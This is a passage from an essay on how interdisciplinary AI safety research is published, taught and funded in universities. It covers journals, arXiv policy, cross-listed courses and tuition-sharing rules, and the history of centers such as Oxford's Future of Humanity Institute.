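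Workshops attached to the big AI conferences are quick and welcoming. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, set out the shutdown problem and appeared at a workshop on AI and ethics. Two years later, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published *The Off-Switch Game* in the main program of IJCAI, one of the leading AI conferences. It modeled shutdown as a small game with a solution, a form that AI referees knew how to check. The two papers also differ in content, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of putting the problem in a form familiar to AI researchers, but the second paper shows what a mainstream AI venue could accept on the subject. In a tenure file, a workshop paper counts mostly as a sign of work in progress. According to the founders of the Alignment Journal, which began inviting its first submissions in 2026, workshops filter poorly for quality and do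 not provide formal publications that help a career.

Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK) suits agent foundations better than any other established conference. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, started it in 1986, and it meets every two years. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers attend and referee. Its subjects include the logic of knowledge and belief, the foundations of game theory, and reasoning with limited time or computing power. In 2017 it accepted a short account of logical induction by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Logical induction is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved.

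TARK solves the referee problem by keeping one small community together for decades, so an economist there has probably reviewed logicians before. But it accepts only a few dozen papers each time, and experiments on trained models fall outside its usual subjects, so only the first half of the shutdown paper would fit. In a tenure case, a theoretical computer scientist gets some credit for a TARK paper, but an economist gets almost none until a journal publishes the full version.

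Some economics journals object to publishing a paper that has already appeared in full in conference proceedings. The ACM Conference on Economics and Computation, which draws both economists and computer scientists, lets them publish only a one-page abstract in its proceedings and save the full paper for a journal.

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) began in 2018 and draws on computer science, philosophy, law and the social sciences. In its first year it accepted 38% of submissions (61 of 162), compared with roughly a quarter at the largest machine-learning conferences. Its scope includes AI governance and the ethics of alignment, but much of the program is about systems already in use, as at FAccT, the main fairness conference. A computer science committee will usually rank an AIES paper below one at NeurIPS or ICML, the two best-known machine-learning conferences,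 and a law or philosophy committee may not know what to compare it with.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, days before an international summit on AI. The conference covers technical safety, ethics and policy together, which few others do. It is too new for hiring committees to rely on its reputation, so for now speakers benefit more from the people they meet there than from listing the talk on a CV.

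The large conferences now accept some kinds of work they used to turn away. ICML opened a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. Papers in these tracks argue for a view about the field and do not have to report new results. ICML publishes its accepted position papers in the same proceedings as the rest, with titles that begin with "Position", so a committee that respects ICML will probably give them some credit, though slightly less than for a regular paper. The referees come mainly from machine learning, so a lawyer who submits an argument about liability may get reports from people who have never read a liability case. AAAI, another leading AI conference, added a special track on alignment for its 2025 meeting. Journals also occasionally publish special issues on the philosophy of alignment.

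Much of the discussion has taken place outside journals, conferences and preprint servers, on the Alignment Forum, a website where approved members post and discuss essays and technical results. A post can get detailed criticism from leading researchers within a day. But the Alignment Journal's founders point out that only the most popular work gets deep scrutiny, and that universities give experts no credit for providing it. Tenure committees count a post as outreach or not at all, even if it has been more influential than any of the candidate's papers.

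### A journal for alignment

The Alignment Journal is the most direct attempt to fill the gap. According to its founding announcement, it launched with eight senior editors, including Hadfield-Menell, now at MIT, and Benjamin Van Roy, a professor at Stanford. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, is an adviser. Charitable funders paid for the journal's first year, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

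Its founders want to pay referees, probably between $500 and $2,000 a paper. Under one version of the scheme, a referee gets $100 plus $20 a page, and double that for an excellent report. The referee gets another $100 for each week saved before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. A referee who wrote an excellent report on a 20-page paper, delivered it two weeks early and wrote the summary would earn $1,000 + $200 + $300 = $1,500. Researchers can also volunteer to referee a particular paper. Both ideas are attractive to an editor who sends out fifteen invitations to find two referees. The founders admit that some government employees may not take the money and that other academics may find the payments odd.

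The journal's scope is narrower than its name suggests. A paper's main claim should still matter after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The editors will usually reject, without review, benchmarks, tests of dangerous behavior that bring no theoretical advance, and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. They are unlikely for now to consider work on AI governance at all. The shutdown paper fits almost exactly because its experiments test a theorem, but a paper with only the experiments might not. Even a journal founded for work between fields needs to limit its scope, and this one favors work close to mathematics.

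Publishing in the journal is risky for an untenured author. It does not accept work already published in another journal, and a paper it publishes cannot later go to a better-known one. But the author gets referees who understand both of the paper's fields, and the paper may also interest senior professors who could later write her tenure letters.

### Categories on arXiv

Many of these papers appear first on arXiv, a preprint server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. Machine-learning researchers follow its daily announcements closely, so they can easily miss a paper that is not posted there. Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in the relevant subjects check that each submission is proper research and belongs in its category, but they do not referee it.

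An author submitting to arXiv chooses one primary category and can ask to cross-list the paper in others, so that it also appears in their announcements. The shutdown paper could go in several categories in arXiv's *Category Taxonomy*. Its decision theory comes under theoretical economics (econ.TH), its game theory has a computer science category (cs.GT), and its experiments belong in machine learning (cs.LG). A section on the law of off switches would fit Computers and Society (cs.CY), which covers public policy, legal questions and computer ethics. The description of cs.LG mentions fairness and robustness, but no computer science category mentions alignment. There is no general category for philosophy, law or political science.

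Cross-listing on arXiv can put a paper in front of economists and computer scientists on the same day, with little effort. Moderators can move a paper to another category or remove a cross-listing they consider inappropriate. According to arXiv's *Submission Guidelines*, someone submitting to a category for the first time may also need an endorsement, in which an established author vouches for them. Graduate students can usually get one from an adviser, but a lawyer or an independent researcher may not know anyone who can give it.

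### The 2025 rule on position papers

At the end of October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Authors have to supply proof of acceptance, and workshop review generally does not count. arXiv made the change because, as 404 Media reported, it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them easy to produce with language models and little more than annotated bibliographies. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules, under which moderators had accepted such papers only at their discretion.

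arXiv's peer-review rule for position papers does not affect research articles, including empirical studies of how AI affects society. Its effect on conceptual work depends on how moderators draw the line. A proof of a theorem about shutdown is a research article, and an argument that states should require off switches is a position paper, but a philosophy paper that distinguishes three senses of "intend" could be classed as either. The general list of *Policies for specific content types* also excludes opinion pieces and proposals for future research, which suits the field poorly because its well-known documents include research agendas. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, is largely a list of problems worth working on, and it became one of the most cited papers in the subject as an arXiv preprint. Under the present rule, moderators might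 well have asked for proof that it had been peer reviewed.

The main drawback is delay. Before the change, a governance researcher could post a response to a draft law within days, if the moderators let it through. Now the researcher has to wait for a decision from a journal or a conference's position track, which usually takes several months and may come after the vote. Some authors will add a formal model or a small survey so that the paper counts as research, which does not always improve it. The change affects professors less than think tank staff, who often publish only reports, because professors would have sent the paper to a journal anyway.

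An author can appeal but must explain how the paper fits the category, and arXiv may require acceptance by a conventional journal before considering the appeal. The rule covers only computer science, so a decision theorist can still submit a conceptual paper to econ.TH, though moderators there could move it or adopt the same rule.

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, has faced the same flood. In November 2025 it stopped accepting papers about AI, including theories about AI's future, for about three months, though it considered empirical social research on AI case by case. It had already stopped taking arts and humanities papers, including philosophy. Its director, the sociologist Philip Cohen, explained that much of the junk was in philosophy, religion and language studies and that no moderators worked in the humanities.

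Authors whom these servers turn away can still post their work elsewhere. Lawyers use SSRN and philosophers use PhilArchive, and Stanford's library has offered its repository to Stanford authors affected by the arXiv rule. The Alignment Journal requires a public preprint, which can be on arXiv, SSRN or PhilPapers, among others. A philosopher's paper on PhilArchive will reach other philosophers, but machine-learning researchers who might have seen it cross-listed on arXiv will probably miss it.

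## Cross-listed courses and degree programs

Publications help a researcher get a post, but whether the university refills that post after she leaves depends more on teaching. A philosophy department replaces a retiring logician because its majors have to take logic, and it would do so even if nobody there had published on logic for ten years.

A rough calculation shows how many posts a degree can support. Suppose forty students graduate each year in a subject whose major requires ten courses. The department must offer 400 course places a year, or sixteen classes of 25. If each professor teaches four classes a year, the major needs four professors, and those classes still need teachers when a research grant runs out. A single elective with 25 students supports a quarter of one post, and the department can drop it without stopping anyone from graduating.

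Small degree programs are also at risk. Kelchen (2026) notes in *Do Responsibility Center Management Budget Models Encourage Entrepreneurship?* that states such as Indiana and Ohio are encouraging or forcing universities to close programs with few graduates. Many universities offer a cognitive science major, but almost none offer one in AI risk research, so the field is taught mostly through single courses. Universities usually cross-list such a course to open it to students from more than one department.

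### Two codes, one classroom

Suppose a computer science department hires the candidate who works on AI shutdown, and she designs a course on shutdown that philosophy students could also take. A cross-listed course has one room and one syllabus but appears in the catalog under two codes, such as CS 340 and PHIL 340. Cross-listing a course takes much more work than cross-listing a preprint, because computer science's curriculum committee examines the syllabus and then philosophy's committee does too. If the philosophers want two more weeks on ethics, the computer scientists may have to approve the course again.

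The two committees will probably also want different prerequisites. Computer science might ask for probability and machine learning, and philosophy for a course in logic or ethics. If she requires all of them, hardly anyone outside a double major can enroll, but if she requires none, she spends the first weeks teaching each half of the class what the other half already knows.

Each department also decides what a cross-listed course counts toward. Philosophy might accept it as an advanced elective, while computer science accepts it only as a free elective that doesn't count toward the major's requirements. A computer science student who needs one more technical elective will then take another course. This decision can affect enrollment more than listing the course under a second code does.

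Cross-listing a course does not make its content interdisciplinary. According to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, the vast majority of courses, even cross-listed ones, stay within one discipline and are taught by a professor trained in it. *Teaching Across Boundaries* (2019), a study of how educators set up multidisciplinary courses, also notes that some educators develop these courses in isolation.

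A second teacher from the other field would help, but team teaching is expensive. Department chairs told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, for *The Academic Humanities Today*, that administrators expect a class with two professors to attract twice as many students, which doesn't happen. Professors can also end up team teaching on top of their normal load. The GW Hatchet's *University focus on collaboration stymied by administrative obstacles* (2016) describes an introductory sustainability course at George Washington University that the geography chair, Lisa Benton-Short, taught with five colleagues. The university paid extra for team teaching but did not count it toward a professor's required courses. An untenured professor would be unwise to volunteer on those terms.

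### Who receives the tuition

Universities have traditionally given each unit roughly the budget it had the year before. Under a newer system, responsibility center management (RCM), a college receives revenue according to its enrollment, pays its own costs and contributes to shared services such as computing. Among the 154 public research universities Kelchen studied, the number using RCM rose from 13 in 2004–05 to 58 in 2023–24. The formulas usually pay colleges, and a dean decides how much reaches each department. For simplicity, the illustration below assumes that the university pays departments directly.

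Sixty students take the shutdown course, and each brings $1,500 in tuition, for a total of $90,000. Each student's tuition goes to the department whose course code they enroll under. Forty enroll under philosophy and twenty under computer science, so philosophy receives $60,000 and computer science receives $30,000. The computer science professor teaches the course alone, and her department pays her salary. If her time on the course costs $40,000, computer science loses $10,000, even though the university receives $50,000 more than her time costs. Her chair also knows that sixty students in an ordinary programming course would have brought the department the full $90,000.

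Universities use several other rules to divide tuition. Temple University's *Interdisciplinary Collaboration Committee Report and Recommendations* (2023) describes a rule that sends tuition to the instructor's home unit. In the University of Delaware's *New Budget Model FY 2018*, 75% of undergraduate tuition goes to the instructor's college and 25% to the student's. The University of Michigan's *Course Listing* (2017) explains that half of undergraduate tuition goes to the unit where the student is enrolled and half to the unit that teaches the course. For a cross-listed course, one home unit receives the entire teaching half. If the departments instead run separate sections that meet together, they divide the teaching half in proportion to their numbers of students.

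This table applies each rule to the same $90,000, assuming that the forty students belong to philosophy and the twenty to computer science.

| Rule | Computer science | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Money follows the course code | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Temple | $90,000 | $0 |
| Delaware | $75,000 | $15,000 |
| Michigan, cross-listed, computer science as home unit | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Michigan, cross-listed, philosophy as home unit | $15,000 | $75,000 |
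| Michigan, sections that meet together | $30,000 | $60,000 |

At Michigan, the choice of home unit moves $45,000 between the departments, so the professor should settle it before she fills in the form. Temple's rule pays computer science in full, but it gives the philosophy chair a reason to discourage students from taking the course, because philosophy loses the tuition of each student who enrolls.

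Any formula that divides a fixed $90,000 will disappoint someone. UC Davis' *Resources on the Incentive-Based Budget Model for Undergraduate Tuition* describes a partial way around this. Credit hours make up 60% of the university's formula, and each unit counts either the hours taught by people it pays or the hours under its own course codes, whichever total is higher. In the best case, computer science counts all sixty students and philosophy counts forty of them again. The university-wide pool stays the same size, so every other unit receives slightly less.

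The two chairs could also make a private deal. Under the course-code rule, philosophy could give computer science $25,000, leaving computer science with $55,000 and philosophy with $35,000. But they would have to negotiate this for every shared course, and again whenever either chair is replaced.

### Do these budgets really discourage shared teaching?

In most of the discussions that Temple University's committee held, people named financial barriers, particularly responsibility center management (RCM), as the root cause of the limits on interdisciplinary programs. The committee agreed that some of these limits were real. Organizers of joint programs carefully split the courses evenly between the colleges, and the committee saw no reason to think that a 50/50 split always gives students the best program.

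But the committee also found that some complaints came from misreading the budget model, and its examples suggest other obstacles. An undergraduate degree in science, technology and society stalled over finances and logistics, and the committee observed that few such projects get far without a chair or dean behind them. It also asked staff from several colleges to plan a combined neuroscience program, but their enthusiasm waned and they proposed only small changes. Some members concluded that a combined degree would need an explicit order from the provost, the university's chief academic officer.

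Competition for students can also produce too many courses. In Penn State's *Budget Working Group* (2023), several groups worried that the budget model encouraged colleges to create new courses to gain credit hours. Portland State University's *Modeling Interdisciplinary Futures* (2022), which draws on interviews with 20 current and former chairs, describes a "culture of competition" and uncontrolled growth in the university's themed clusters of courses. Where enrollment brings in money, a department may prefer to start its own AI ethics course and keep all the students, even if another department already teaches one.

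The broadest evidence suggests that the formulas have weaker effects than their supporters or critics expect. Kelchen compared the 58 universities that adopted RCM with the 96 that did not and found no evidence that adoption changed the number or types of master's programs or the number of degrees awarded. An earlier study by Choi, which Kelchen summarizes, found more master's graduates and fewer doctoral graduates after adoption, so the effect on degrees is still in dispute. Neither study counted shared courses. If a formula meant to reward new programs has not produced noticeably more of them, it may not have eliminated many shared courses either. But a chair can refuse to share a course in a short email, while a new degree takes years to set up, so the formulas may affect shared courses more than degree programs. It is fairly clear from the interviews that these budgets make courses harder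 to share, but the interviews cannot show how many courses universities lose as a result.

### Courses and degrees in AI safety

Rob Reich, a political philosopher based mainly in Stanford's political science department, noticed students leaving the social sciences, and to some degree the humanities, for computer science. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), a talk about government AI safety institutes, Reich describes the computer science major as a conveyor belt that delivered students to technology companies without much thought about policy. He could have launched courses from political science or philosophy but chose to teach with the computer scientists. He created a course on ethics, policy and technological change with another political scientist and Mehran Sahami, who taught Stanford's introductory programming class and now chairs computer science. The course's main code,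 CS 182, is in computer science, and Stanford has also listed it under political science and philosophy.

The course led to a book, *System Error*, and to online classes for people in the technology industry. Teaching it also led Reich to research on AI safety and governance, and he spent most of a year at the US AI Safety Institute. But Reich had an established post, and Sahami taught the largest class on campus, so they could attract students from both of their fields and did not depend on the course for promotion. A new assistant professor would find it harder to do the same.

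Computer science departments have also started AI safety courses on their own. At Harvard, the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught a graduate course on the subject in the fall of 2025. Running a course within one department avoids the problem of sharing tuition, but lawyers and philosophers then take part only as guest speakers, if at all.

The University of Florida's *Research and Resources* (2026) describes a two-year interdisciplinary master's in AI safety, which the university was still developing in April 2026. It consists of three graduate certificates, each with three courses, followed by a project with an industry partner. The first certificate covers the ethics of emerging technologies and their social, political and environmental context. The second covers the technical and philosophical foundations of safety, from risk assessment to provably safe systems, and the third covers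 AI governance at the organizational, national and global levels.

The owner is the Renwick Program, part of the engineering college's leadership institute. University of Florida alumni Glenn and Deborah Renwick paid to establish the program. Its *People and Contact* page lists faculty in computer science, anthropology, philosophy, law and medicine. The director, Sonja Schmer-Galunder, is in computer science, and the philosopher Duncan Purves is a fellow.

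The certificates are a cautious design because the university can keep whichever one is popular if too few students want the full degree. But each certificate is close to what an existing department might teach, so students may learn ethics, engineering and policy separately and have to connect them in the final project.

The University of Florida's budget formula should make it fairly easy for engineering to borrow teachers from other colleges. Under the university's *RCM Nuts & Bolts* (2010), 70% of tuition goes to the college that teaches a course and 30% to the college of the student's major, and the *FY25 State and Tuition Allocation College Summary* uses the same split. If a philosopher taught a course to engineering's master's students, the college of liberal arts would therefore receive most of the tuition for it. However, the formula excludes programs funded by their own fees, so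 the master's would have to be an ordinary degree.

Another Florida master's program includes AI ethics and alignment among its courses, alongside biostatistics and medical image analysis. The 30-credit program began in fall 2026, according to the University of Florida's *UF College of Medicine launches AI in biomedical and health sciences master's* (2026). The College of Medicine runs the program and promotes it partly on the salaries graduates can expect. Students who would not apply for a degree in AI safety will encounter the subject there, but the college is more likely to hire specialists in medical AI than in alignment.

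The University of Cambridge has gone furthest in making the subject a separate degree with its MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, a one-year master's, although AI is only one of the dangers it covers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which researches threats to human survival, hosts the program, and Prospects' *Global Risk and Resilience* lists the degree under the School of Arts and Humanities. Applications are open for October 2027, and students from any academic background can apply.

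Students take two core modules, at least four electives and eight hours of training in methods for studying the future. A dissertation counts for half the mark. The electives change each year with the research interests of the staff, so the amount of teaching on AI depends on who works there. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* lists Charlotte Hammer as an assistant professor in Global Risk and Resilience, with health security as a specialty. Her teaching post is in the degree's own subject, which is rare in this field, but it is not in AI.

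A committee at Temple University recommended that interdisciplinary institutes neither grant degrees nor serve as a professor's tenure home, and that the Graduate School house new interdisciplinary graduate programs, as graduate schools do at Arizona, Washington and Virginia Tech. A graduate school belongs to no single department, so a program there doesn't need the support of a skeptical department chair. But it usually has few professors of its own, so its programs still have to borrow teachers from departments.

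CSER also supervises a University of Cambridge PhD in Global Risk and Resilience. Students can now earn both a master's and a doctorate in the subject without joining an older discipline, but hardly any departments advertise jobs for graduates in it.

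## Interdisciplinary centers as a partial fix

Graduates of a course on global risk, like the candidate who studies AI shutdown, will probably find work more easily at a research center than in a department. A research center is a university unit organized around a topic. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies brought psychologists and linguists together in the 1960s, and since 2005 several universities have opened centers that study catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

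### What a center can offer

Suppose a center offers the candidate a three-year contract funded by a donor's grant. Her office is between an economist's and a machine-learning researcher's, so she can get criticism of both halves of her work in one afternoon. She teaches little or not at all, and her director does not mind that her papers belong to two fields.

Her formal employer, though, is the university, usually acting through a host department. The host's staff approve the job advertisement, help choose the selection panel, run the payroll and hold the grant in one of their accounts. Most centers cannot grant tenure or award degrees. When her three years end, she needs a new grant or a job in a department, which will judge her by the same standards as before.

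Hosts also have reasons to be wary. A center with forty staff on contracts averaging two and a half years would need to make or renew sixteen appointments a year, while a department of sixty professors who each stay for thirty years would make two. The department's administrators would have eight times as many appointments to process for the center as for the department itself. Grants often pay for extra administrators, but the host has to recruit and manage them.

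A host can therefore close a center without voting to do so. If the host stops approving appointments, the imaginary center loses sixteen people in the first year and has nobody left after two and a half years, even if it still has money.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Something close to this happened at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The two histories of the institute are Sandberg's memoir and *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a chapter by a journalist who interviewed former staff. Both rely mainly on people from the institute's side.

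The Future of Humanity Institute began in 2005, when James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, gave Oxford more than £70 million. A small part of the gift paid for a few researchers for three years. Their director was Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had come to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow, and the Faculty of Philosophy hosted them.

For several years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. It took on work to bring in money, including a European project on the ethics of human enhancement and, later, a study of risk models for the insurer Amlin. Professors from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, and Sandberg recalls that this limited some hires to people whose work other academics would understand. The researchers published 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007.

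From about 2011 the institute turned towards AI. Bostrom had been writing a book on threats to humanity, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. The institute's main backers gave about £4.2 million in total between 2005 and 2016. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks, then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the philosophy faculty's history.

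At its peak, just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff. A new program gave young researchers two-year posts, and scholarships supported Oxford doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. The students earned their degrees in their own departments, a sensible arrangement because the institute could not award any.

Hiring senior people was harder. According to Sandberg, senior appointments in disciplines that belonged to another faculty were "nearly impossible to arrange". This meant that an institute founded to mix disciplines could easily recruit leaders only from its host faculty's discipline. The rules also favored candidates with conventional careers, such as postdocs from elite universities, which he says practically blocked the institute from hiring some people from under-represented groups.

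Spending money was slow as well. An administrator at the institute coined a joke unit, "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. It took that many emails to get one small grant into the institute's account within the faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. The delays also kept a larger project from expanding. Early in the pandemic, Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the institute, led a group that forecast the spread of COVID-19. A donor offered money to extend the forecasts to the whole world, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid outside software engineers.

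In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Much of the £13.3 million grant remained unspent. Sandberg attributes this to the freezes and to the faculty's limited capacity for processing appointments. At roughly £80,000 per person per year, the grant could have paid forty people for about four years. Instead, contracts ended and people left. The institute's largest team became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI in 2021. By June 2022, staff numbers had fallen to their 2017 level.

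Senior staff considered handing management to a chief executive while Bostrom directed the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, or leaving the university, but many valued the connection with Oxford. They also discussed moving to the physics faculty, but the move never happened. Some staff suspected that the philosophers had blocked it, though Ough offers no evidence beyond their suspicion. In late 2023 the philosophy faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. One researcher learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come about his computer. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

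### Why did Oxford close it?

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. An Oxford spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and, after doing so, had decided to close the institute. The spokesperson praised the institute's contribution and expected researchers elsewhere at Oxford to continue the work. Bostrom says Oxford told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

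Former staff also say the institute was difficult to host. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior manager, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The university reprimanded staff for using Gmail and for traveling without risk assessments. Ough's earlier article, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, reports that the institute once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the bill. None of these problems would close a research group by itself, but dozens of them could make a faculty reluctant to do it favors.

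Sandberg accepts part of the blame, writing that "we did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to build a stable relationship with the faculty. He also describes serious missteps in messages to other parts of the university, and an informal management style that did not suit forty people. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up the program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with Oxford. The letter reached the faculty against Cotton-Barratt's wishes. The institute also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which, according to staff, annoyed the university.

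Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". This difference mattered less in the early years, when the institute depended on academic grants and had to publish like everyone else. Large gifts with few conditions removed that pressure, and the institute drifted further from the faculty.

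A few critics thought the research was poor. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, told Ough that much of it was low quality and perhaps harmful to people's understanding of global risk. She objected to treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers, because the same institutions and incentives can raise several risks at once. An Oxford academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for the institute. Seth Baum, who works at a think tank on catastrophic risk, disagreed and credited Bostrom's group with years of serious research behind its public claims.

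There were also scandals. Some of the staff had been visiting the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning large gifts to work on humanity's long-term future. His business collapsed in late 2022 and turned out to be a fraud. In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996. He had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur while describing how others would hear the claim. He released the email because he had learned that a critic, Émile Torres, was likely to do so. Torres and others saw both the email and the apology as evidence that concern for the far future was rooted in eugenics, and some of Bostrom's own colleagues found the apology insensitive.

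Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere. During those seven months he could not contact his colleagues, and the university would not discuss the institute's future with anyone else because it regarded this as a matter for the director, so the institute had no one to negotiate for it when it most needed someone.

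The freeze began in 2020, before Cotton-Barratt's resignation, the fraud and the publication of the email, so none of these can have caused it. They might still have affected the decision in late 2023 not to renew contracts. Bostrom asked whether the email had played a part, and by his account Oxford said it had not.

Lack of capacity is a good explanation for the freeze, because the institute had been growing quickly and had more staff than its host could easily manage. It is a weaker explanation for what the faculty did next. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab, also in the Faculty of Philosophy, with entirely new staff. A small new lab is less work than an institute with a long history of disputes, so the two decisions are compatible. Still, they suggest that the faculty was willing to house AI research but did not want this institute to do it.

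It is still possible that the philosophers thought the work weak, found the institute exhausting, or feared more bad publicity. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to be interviewed, and Oxford answered Ough's detailed questions with its existing statement. The faculty's internal papers from 2020 would probably clear up much of this, but they are not public. As far as outsiders can tell, the institute's history is good evidence that a host can stop a well-funded center, but weak evidence of whether the host was right to do so.

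The institute's staff had anticipated the danger in 2019, when they brainstormed what could destroy the institute and many of them suggested administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze.

### Centers that made other choices

Four other university centers have worked on similar questions, and all four opened after FHI.

| Center | University | Opened | Host | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
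| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford | 2005 | Faculty of Philosophy | Closed April 2024 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge | 2012 | Institute for Technology and Humanity | Open |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Cambridge | 2016 | Institute for Technology and Humanity | Open |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Berkeley | 2016 | Berkeley AI Research Lab | Open |
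| Global Priorities Institute | Oxford | 2018 | Faculty of Philosophy | Closed July 2025 |

Oxford's philosophy faculty hosted both of the centers that closed. With only five cases, that could be a coincidence, particularly since the two were run very differently.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) studied how people can do the most good, mainly through philosophy and economics, and tried to do work those disciplines respected. Its philosophers published in leading journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, and its program for young economists sent people on to universities including Stanford, MIT, Chicago and the London School of Economics. One of its philosophers, Elliott Thornley, worked on the same problem as the hypothetical candidate. He published the decision theory of shutdown in *Philosophical Studies*, and he and his co-authors presented experiments on it at a technical AI safety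 conference, so the two halves of the project reached different readers.

In his book, Ough contrasted the two institutes, noting that the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was "more academically legible" and had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy. GPI closed that summer. Its farewell page lists its publications and placements but gives no reason for the closure.

GPI's staff benefited from this legibility because they left with records that departments could judge. Lucius Caviola, a psychologist there, is now an assistant professor at Cambridge. But legibility did not give the institute a permanent budget. Open Philanthropy gave it £2,395,000 for operating costs in two grants, sending the money through both Oxford and an outside charity. Even the director's secure job was elsewhere. Eva Vivalt wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that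 she was taking leave from the University of Toronto and would return in the fall to teach.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley relied on professors who already had tenure. Its founder, Stuart Russell, is a computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. By 2022, the center had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated professors and around 30 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, with branches at Michigan and Cornell (CHAI, 2022). In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) describes it as part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab and says gifts from independent donors support it.

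CHAI runs on soft money, as FHI did, but depends on it much less. If every donor withdrew, Russell and his colleagues would still be professors, and their students would still be finishing doctorates in computer science, which employers recognize. CHAI doesn't have to persuade a department to hire its leaders, because their department hired them years ago for other work. CHAI's *Our People* page also lists an assistant to Russell employed by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers and can hire staff for them without going through the university's hiring process.

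The approach has held up so far. CHAI held its tenth annual workshop in June 2026 and invited about 250 people. But the center's research can be only as broad as its professors' expertise. Most of them are computer scientists and a couple are psychologists, so they can protect technical work on AI safety better than other work. A political scientist has held a fellowship there to study AI governance, but he had a temporary post without a department's support, much as he would have had at FHI.

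The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at Cambridge began with a ten-year, £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, listed partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, led respectively by Bostrom, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and Russell. The grant came to about £1 million a year for the whole network, much less than FHI received at its height, but it let CFI plan for a decade. Sandberg concluded from FHI's history that long-term funding with few restrictions is more valuable than a larger amount of funding.

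Spreading the center across universities also limited the damage from losing one partner. By September 2026, the University of Cambridge's page for prospective donors, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, named Imperial and Berkeley as partners but no longer Oxford. The philosopher Huw Price, CFI's first director, writes in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* that it opened in October 2016. Its ten years of core funding would therefore have run out in October 2026, so the model is only beginning to be tested without that funding.

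Meanwhile, Cambridge has given CFI a more stable host, the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which also contains the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and a newer center on human-inspired AI. The institute runs master's and doctoral programs, and its centers are not run by a single discipline. In May 2026 its *Academic staff* page had 27 entries, including assistant and associate professors as well as researchers. CSER's director, Sonja Amadae, is a professor of international and global history.

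CSER has tried to secure its future by teaching a master's degree in Global Risk and Resilience, but this has not yet led to permanent jobs at Cambridge. In 2024 the university advertised for two people to lead the new degree, on four-year contracts at £45,585 to £57,696 a year (University of Cambridge, *Assistant Professor*, 2024). It later described the degree as popular but again offered only a fixed term (University of Cambridge, *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*). Fixed terms are a reasonable way to start when a university is unsure how many students will come. But the degree will provide a real home for CSER's research only if Cambridge makes the posts permanent when those contracts end.

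Stanford placed its center higher up, under the university's research office, so no single department could freeze its hiring. The Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) launched in 2019, led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, and John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former Stanford provost. It gave grants to professors in every school, who kept their posts in their own departments. Reich, whose ethics course began in computer science, was one of its associate directors.

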